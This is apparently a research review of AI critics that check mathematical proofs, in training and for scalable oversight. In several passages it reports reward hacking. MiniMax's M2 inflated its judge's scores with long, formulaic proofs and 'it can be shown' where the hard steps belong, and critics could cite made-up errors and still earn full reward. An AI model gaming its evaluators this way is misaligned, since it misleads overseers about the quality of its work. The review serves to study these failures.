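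Picking out a sound solution gets harder as the number of flawed ones grows. Suppose one of ten solutions is sound, and the critic prefers it to any given flawed one 90% of the time. The sound solution then ranks first in 39% of cases (0.9⁹) if the critic's mistakes are independent, and in 90% if they all fall on the same problems.

Critics trained on easier problems have their longest record in supervising harder ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues and *Generative Verifiers* tested this use by counting correct final answers.

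Proofs have no final answer to check, so a ranking test needs people to judge every candidate. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *ProofVerifier* (first released as *Proof-RM*), with 48 proofs for each of 18 competition problems from 2024 and 2025. Their 8-billion-parameter critic picked better proofs than the model it started from and did about as well as commercial models. But it was trained on olympiad-level proofs, so the result doesn't show that labels on easier problems would be enough.

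A critic can also get better at judging proofs without getting better at picking right answers. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) found in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* that reinforcement learning improved critics' scores on proofs. On problems with final answers, it did not improve their precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. They conclude that current models often reward style or procedure instead of valid mathematics.

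### Filtering out flawed solutions

A filter passes or rejects each solution separately, so its user cares about how many of the passed solutions are sound. That depends on the critic and on the solver:

share of passed solutions that are sound = p × A / (p × A + (1 − p) × M)

A is the acceptance rate, and M is the share of flawed solutions that the critic wrongly passes. ProcessBench scores don't include M, but a critic that correctly identifies the first wrong step has rejected the solution, so M is at most 1 − E, where E is error-location accuracy.

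On GSM8K, the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K accepts 95.3% of sound solutions and locates the error in 53.1% of flawed ones. If a solver writes 1,000 solutions and 900 are sound, the PRM accepts about 858 of those and at most 47 of the 100 flawed ones, so at least 94.8% of the solutions it accepts are sound.

On Omni-MATH, the same critic accepts 86.3% of sound solutions and locates the error in 29.8% of flawed ones. If only 100 of 1,000 solutions are sound, it accepts about 86 of them and up to 632 of the 900 flawed ones. The minimum share of accepted solutions that are sound drops to 12%, barely above the 10% without the critic.

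Most of that drop comes from the solver. The table gives the guaranteed percentage for each of the critic's two sets of rates with each of three solvers.

| Critic's rates measured on | 90% of solutions sound | 50% sound | 10% sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.8 | 67.0 | 18.4 |
| Omni-MATH | 91.7 | 55.1 | 12.0 |

The critic's lower accuracy on olympiad problems reduces the values down a column by 3 to 12 points, while the weaker solver reduces them along a row by almost 80 points.

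These figures are lower bounds, because a critic that rejects a flawed solution for the wrong step still filters it out. If this PRM rejected every flawed Omni-MATH solution but usually named the wrong step, every solution it passed would be sound, so the true share of sound solutions among those it passes is between 12% and 100%. For that share to reach 90%, the critic would have to reject about 99% of the flawed solutions. Even for o1-mini, the best critic in the original ProcessBench results, the lower bound with this solver is only 29%.

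A stronger solver would produce a higher share of sound solutions, but its remaining errors would probably be harder to catch, as Zhou and colleagues found.

Taking a vote after the critic filters the solutions reduces the harm from errors it misses, since the flawed solutions that remain often have different answers from one another. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested this with DeepCritic on MATH500 and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They removed the solutions that the critic rejected and took the most common answer among the rest, or among all of them if the critic had rejected every one. DeepCritic improved the vote more than the other critics did in most settings, while the untrained 7-billion-parameter model sometimes made it worse.

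### Guiding a revision

If the solver is going to act on a critique, the critic has to be right about more than the verdict. A vague or misplaced objection gives the solver nothing to fix, and a false alarm may lead it to spoil a right solution:

accuracy after revision = accuracy before + share fixed − share spoiled

Yang, Chen and colleagues had two Qwen2.5 solvers write solutions and revise the ones that a critic rejected. The critic was the version of DeepCritic trained on human step labels from PRM800K. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

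| | 7-billion solver, MATH500 | 7-billion solver, AIME | 72-billion solver, MATH500 | 72-billion solver, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 74.0 | 6.67 | 77.0 | 11.67 |
| Untrained 7-billion critic | 72.2 | 8.33 | 76.2 | 13.33 |
| DeepCritic-7B | 77.2 | 11.67 | 82.0 | 15.00 |

On MATH500, DeepCritic's feedback led the larger solver to fix 35 of its 115 wrong solutions and spoil 10 right ones. The untrained critic's feedback spoiled more solutions than it fixed with both solvers, so the training mattered.

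The AIME results are much weaker evidence. The two years' exams have 60 problems in total, so the larger solver's rise from 11.67% to 15.00% means it solved nine problems instead of seven. With the untrained critic, it solved eight. Training the critic therefore added one problem for the larger solver and two for the smaller one.

The larger solver fixed 30% of its wrong solutions on MATH500 but only 3 of 53 (6%) on AIME. Either the critiques got worse on harder problems or the solver couldn't carry out the repairs, and this test can't show which.

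Yang, Chen and colleagues see potential for weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one, because their critic is a tenth the size of the solver. The MATH500 result supports this only for familiar problems, since the critic had trained on MATH. The evidence for harder problems consists of a couple of AIME questions.

Revision tests can also give a critic credit for solving the problem rather than finding errors. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised the larger solver's accuracy on MATH500 to 83.4%, more than DeepCritic did. But it often didn't stop at the first error as instructed, and continued until its critique contained the right answer.

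### Rewarding a solver in training

When a critic is used only to filter solutions, its error rate stays roughly the same. When its verdicts are used to reward a solver, training makes the solutions it approves more common, including any kind of flawed solution it tends to pass. A critic used for reward therefore needs a false-pass rate that is low and stays low as the solver changes.

The results for critics trained on easily obtained labels are mixed. Rewards from Sun, Yu and colleagues' critic improved performance on hard problems under one algorithm and reduced it under another. *RL Tango* trains its critic alongside the solver but relies on answer checks throughout.

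*MaxProof*, a report by the Chinese AI company MiniMax on training its M3 model to write proofs, describes what went wrong with the earlier M2. A single judge model scored M2's proofs against a marking scheme, and the scores kept rising. When MiniMax compared these scores with an independent scorer's, it found that the share of proofs with a high training score but a low independent one had grown from 2.9% to 8.0%.

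The proofs had nearly tripled in length, from 3,500 to 10,000 characters. About 90% of them opened with "We are given", up from 10%, and most had numbered step headings and a section called "Verification". At the hard steps, M2 sometimes wrote "it can be shown" instead of giving the argument. The judge had looked accurate enough in tests, but those tests used a fixed set of proofs, so they couldn't show how M2 would adapt to the judge.

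For M3, MiniMax converted every proof to a standard format before judging it, so that style would matter less. Three judges, built from two frontier models with and without a marking scheme, then scored the proof, and M3 received the lowest of the three scores. Suppose each judge passes 10% of flawed proofs and 90% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent. All three would then pass only 0.1% of flawed proofs, but also only 73% of sound ones. MiniMax accepted rejecting more sound proofs because it reasoned that passing a flawed proof does more damage in training. Real judges make some of the same mistakes, so the actual gain is certainly smaller.

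DeepSeek, another Chinese company, trained its own critic to supply the reward. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a critic that lists a proof's problems and then scores it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). At first, its reward depended only on the score:

score reward = 1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

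A critic could get the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but citing a made-up error, much as *RL Tango*'s critic can get it while flagging the wrong step. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the critiques and trained a second critic to do the same. They multiplied the score reward by the second critic's grade, so a critique that cites a made-up error gets little or no reward even if its score is right. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The second critic gave these grades, so they are less independent than an expert's would be.

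### Certifying a proof

If nobody will read a proof, the critic's approval has to be trustworthy by itself. Shao and colleagues come closest to this with repeated checking. Their system starts with 64 proofs of each problem, critiques each one 64 times, and rewrites the best using the critiques. It stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. They judged 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad fully solved and awarded 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. For the other problems, the model usually identified real flaws in its own proofs.

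Requiring 64 passes helps a lot if a critic catches an error only some of the time. An error that each check has a 10% chance of catching would get through 64 independent checks about once in 850 cases. More checks don't help if the critic never recognizes the error. The rule can also reject many sound proofs. With a 1% false-alarm rate per check, only 53% of them would pass all 64.

A single verdict from a smaller critic is much less reliable. The 8-billion-parameter critic trained by Yang, Wang and colleagues rejected about 57% of the 97 flawed proofs in their test set, up from 44% before training, with rates of 56% to 62% for each type of error. Together with its overall accuracy of 76.8%, the 57% rate implies that it accepted about 90% of sound proofs, the same as before training. If half of all proofs are sound, about 68% of the proofs it accepts would be sound, but that share would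 drop to 19% if only a tenth of all proofs are sound. These are estimates of the actual share, since a verdict on the whole proof doesn't depend on naming a step.

#### Critics on recent olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify* tests critics on the kind of work they would have to certify. It uses 80 problems from ten olympiads, with a focus on contests from 2024 onward. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, most of them to problems that ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the solutions' 1,860 steps, and counted a step as wrong if it lacked sufficient support or built on an earlier mistake.

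The table compares F1 for naming the first wrong step with the average on ProcessBench.

| Critic | ProcessBench | *Hard2Verify* |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, prompted | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5, prompted | – | 69.7 |

The problems, solvers and marking standard all changed at once, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. It also doesn't measure transfer, because the benchmark doesn't compare critics before and after training on easier problems.

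The weaker critics fail by approving almost every step. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it only for a single input, and an open 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance accepted the step. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite problem: critics rejected more correct solutions as difficulty rose. This may be because their problems had short answers. A critic that gets the wrong answer itself can reject a correct solution for not matching, but a proof has no short answer to compare.

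GPT-5 is better at judging whole solutions, where it scores about 90, than at naming the first wrong step. Even so, many of the solutions it approves could be flawed. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions are sound throughout. A critic that judged 90% of the sound solutions and 90% of the flawed ones correctly would approve about 4 sound solutions and 7 flawed ones.

The three solvers also checked their own work. On most problems, each judged a larger share of its steps correctly than it had written correctly. *Hard2Verify* takes this as a sign that critics may not need to be as powerful as the solvers they check. However, a critic can easily outscore the solver while missing many errors. If 60 of a solver's 100 steps are right, a critic that approves every step judges 60 correctly. One that catches 10 of the 40 wrong steps and flags 2 right ones judges 68 correctly, despite missing three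 quarters of the errors.

The comparison also pairs each model with itself. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly failed to find errors in the two stronger models' solutions, a case closer to what scalable oversight is meant for.

Longer reasoning helped more than majority voting. With more reasoning, the open model gpt-oss-120B improved its F1 on single steps from 61.5 to 74.6, while a majority vote over up to 16 short critiques barely helped a smaller model in the same family. A majority vote ignores an error that only a few critiques find, but in Shao and colleagues' 64 checks, one objection is enough to block a proof.

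### Where labels for proofs come from

None of the three proof projects relied mainly on labels from easier problems.

| Project | Problems | Who or what supplied the labels | Easier material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | 17,503 contest problems, mainly olympiad-type | Experts, then the critic itself in the last two rounds | In the starting model's earlier training |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues | OlympiadBench, the USA Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam | Three language models, with checks by people | A small part of the data |
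| MiniMax | Public olympiad-style problems | Frontier models, partly guided by marking schemes | Removed overly simple problems |

Shao and colleagues had experts score a sample of proofs and, later, the critiques. Once the critic was good enough, it took over the labeling. It wrote many critiques of each new proof, and the second critic checked every reported problem. If the second critic confirmed enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof got a 1. Unclear cases were sent to experts or dropped from the dataset. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments. The automated labeling therefore started from expert labels on olympiad-type proofs.

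Yang, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 judge each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash once each, and kept only unanimous verdicts. People then checked a sample from each batch. The proofs in a batch shared a problem source, a prompting method and the model that wrote them. People rejected 12 of the 30 batches because the models' verdicts agreed too little with their own. So five matching verdicts were often not enough on olympiad proofs, and people had to identify the batches that the models judged reliably. In the batches that passed, the models agreed with people 94.3% of the time. The process took under 100 hours of human work for about 20,900 labeled examples.

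MiniMax trained its critic for M3 separately, using the verdicts and error descriptions that remained after it applied the lowest-score rule. Describing the right errors accounted for 70% of the critic's reward and the verdict for 30%, so the critic could earn little by guessing the verdict alone. People contributed reference solutions, mostly from online forums, and example marking schemes, which a model used to write the rest of the schemes.

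Training on labels at the right difficulty doesn't guarantee a good critic either. Yang, Wang and colleagues compared their critic with one that Dekoninck and colleagues had trained from the same model on about 3,000 human-labeled proofs. The Dekoninck critic scored 82.0% on its own benchmark, 11 points above the starting model, but 64.6% on Yang, Wang and colleagues' test, 7 points below the starting model. Variety in the proofs seems to matter as well as their difficulty.

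There is still a strong case for starting with labels on easier problems. DeepCritic and *GenPRM* both improved substantially at locating errors in olympiad solutions after training on MATH problems, and such labels are cheap or already public. The proof projects also started from models that had already learned mathematical reasoning. Shao and colleagues used one trained on mathematics and code, and Yang, Wang and colleagues used small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

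Shao and colleagues observe that models trained for right final answers often call a proof valid when it has obvious gaps. School problems with short answers offer a critic few chances to learn how much justification a proof needs. To teach this, developers need some labels from people who can judge proofs at the level where the critic will work. How many labels they need is an open question. An experiment could train one critic on MATH and leave another untrained, then give both the same growing set of expert-labeled proofs and measure how many fewer labels the first needs to perform as well as the second.

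### Research mathematics in October 2026

People now want critics to check mathematics harder than olympiad problems. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the manuscripts include claimed solutions to hundreds of open questions.

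OpenAI also released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and warned that some of the others could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised 14 more.

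At this level, expert labels are scarce. The ProcessBench annotators struggled with olympiad problems until they had reference solutions, which don't exist for open questions. Lean could supply some of the missing labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) counts a written proof as correct if its Lean version compiles and a language model confirms that the written steps match it. The second check is necessary because Lean verifies only the formal version, but the language model can make mistakes.

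*LeanPRM* also rewards its critic for judging individual steps, multiplying its accuracy on correct steps by its accuracy on incorrect ones. If steps 5 and 6 of a proof are wrong and the critic flags only step 6, this part of the reward is 1 × ½ = ½. It is zero if the critic approves or rejects every step of a proof that has both correct and incorrect steps.

The sign error in the withdrawn manuscripts is the same type of mistake as in the cosine problem. A critic trained on school mathematics may well be able to check a sign, but in a research paper it also has to follow the argument far enough to determine which sign is right.
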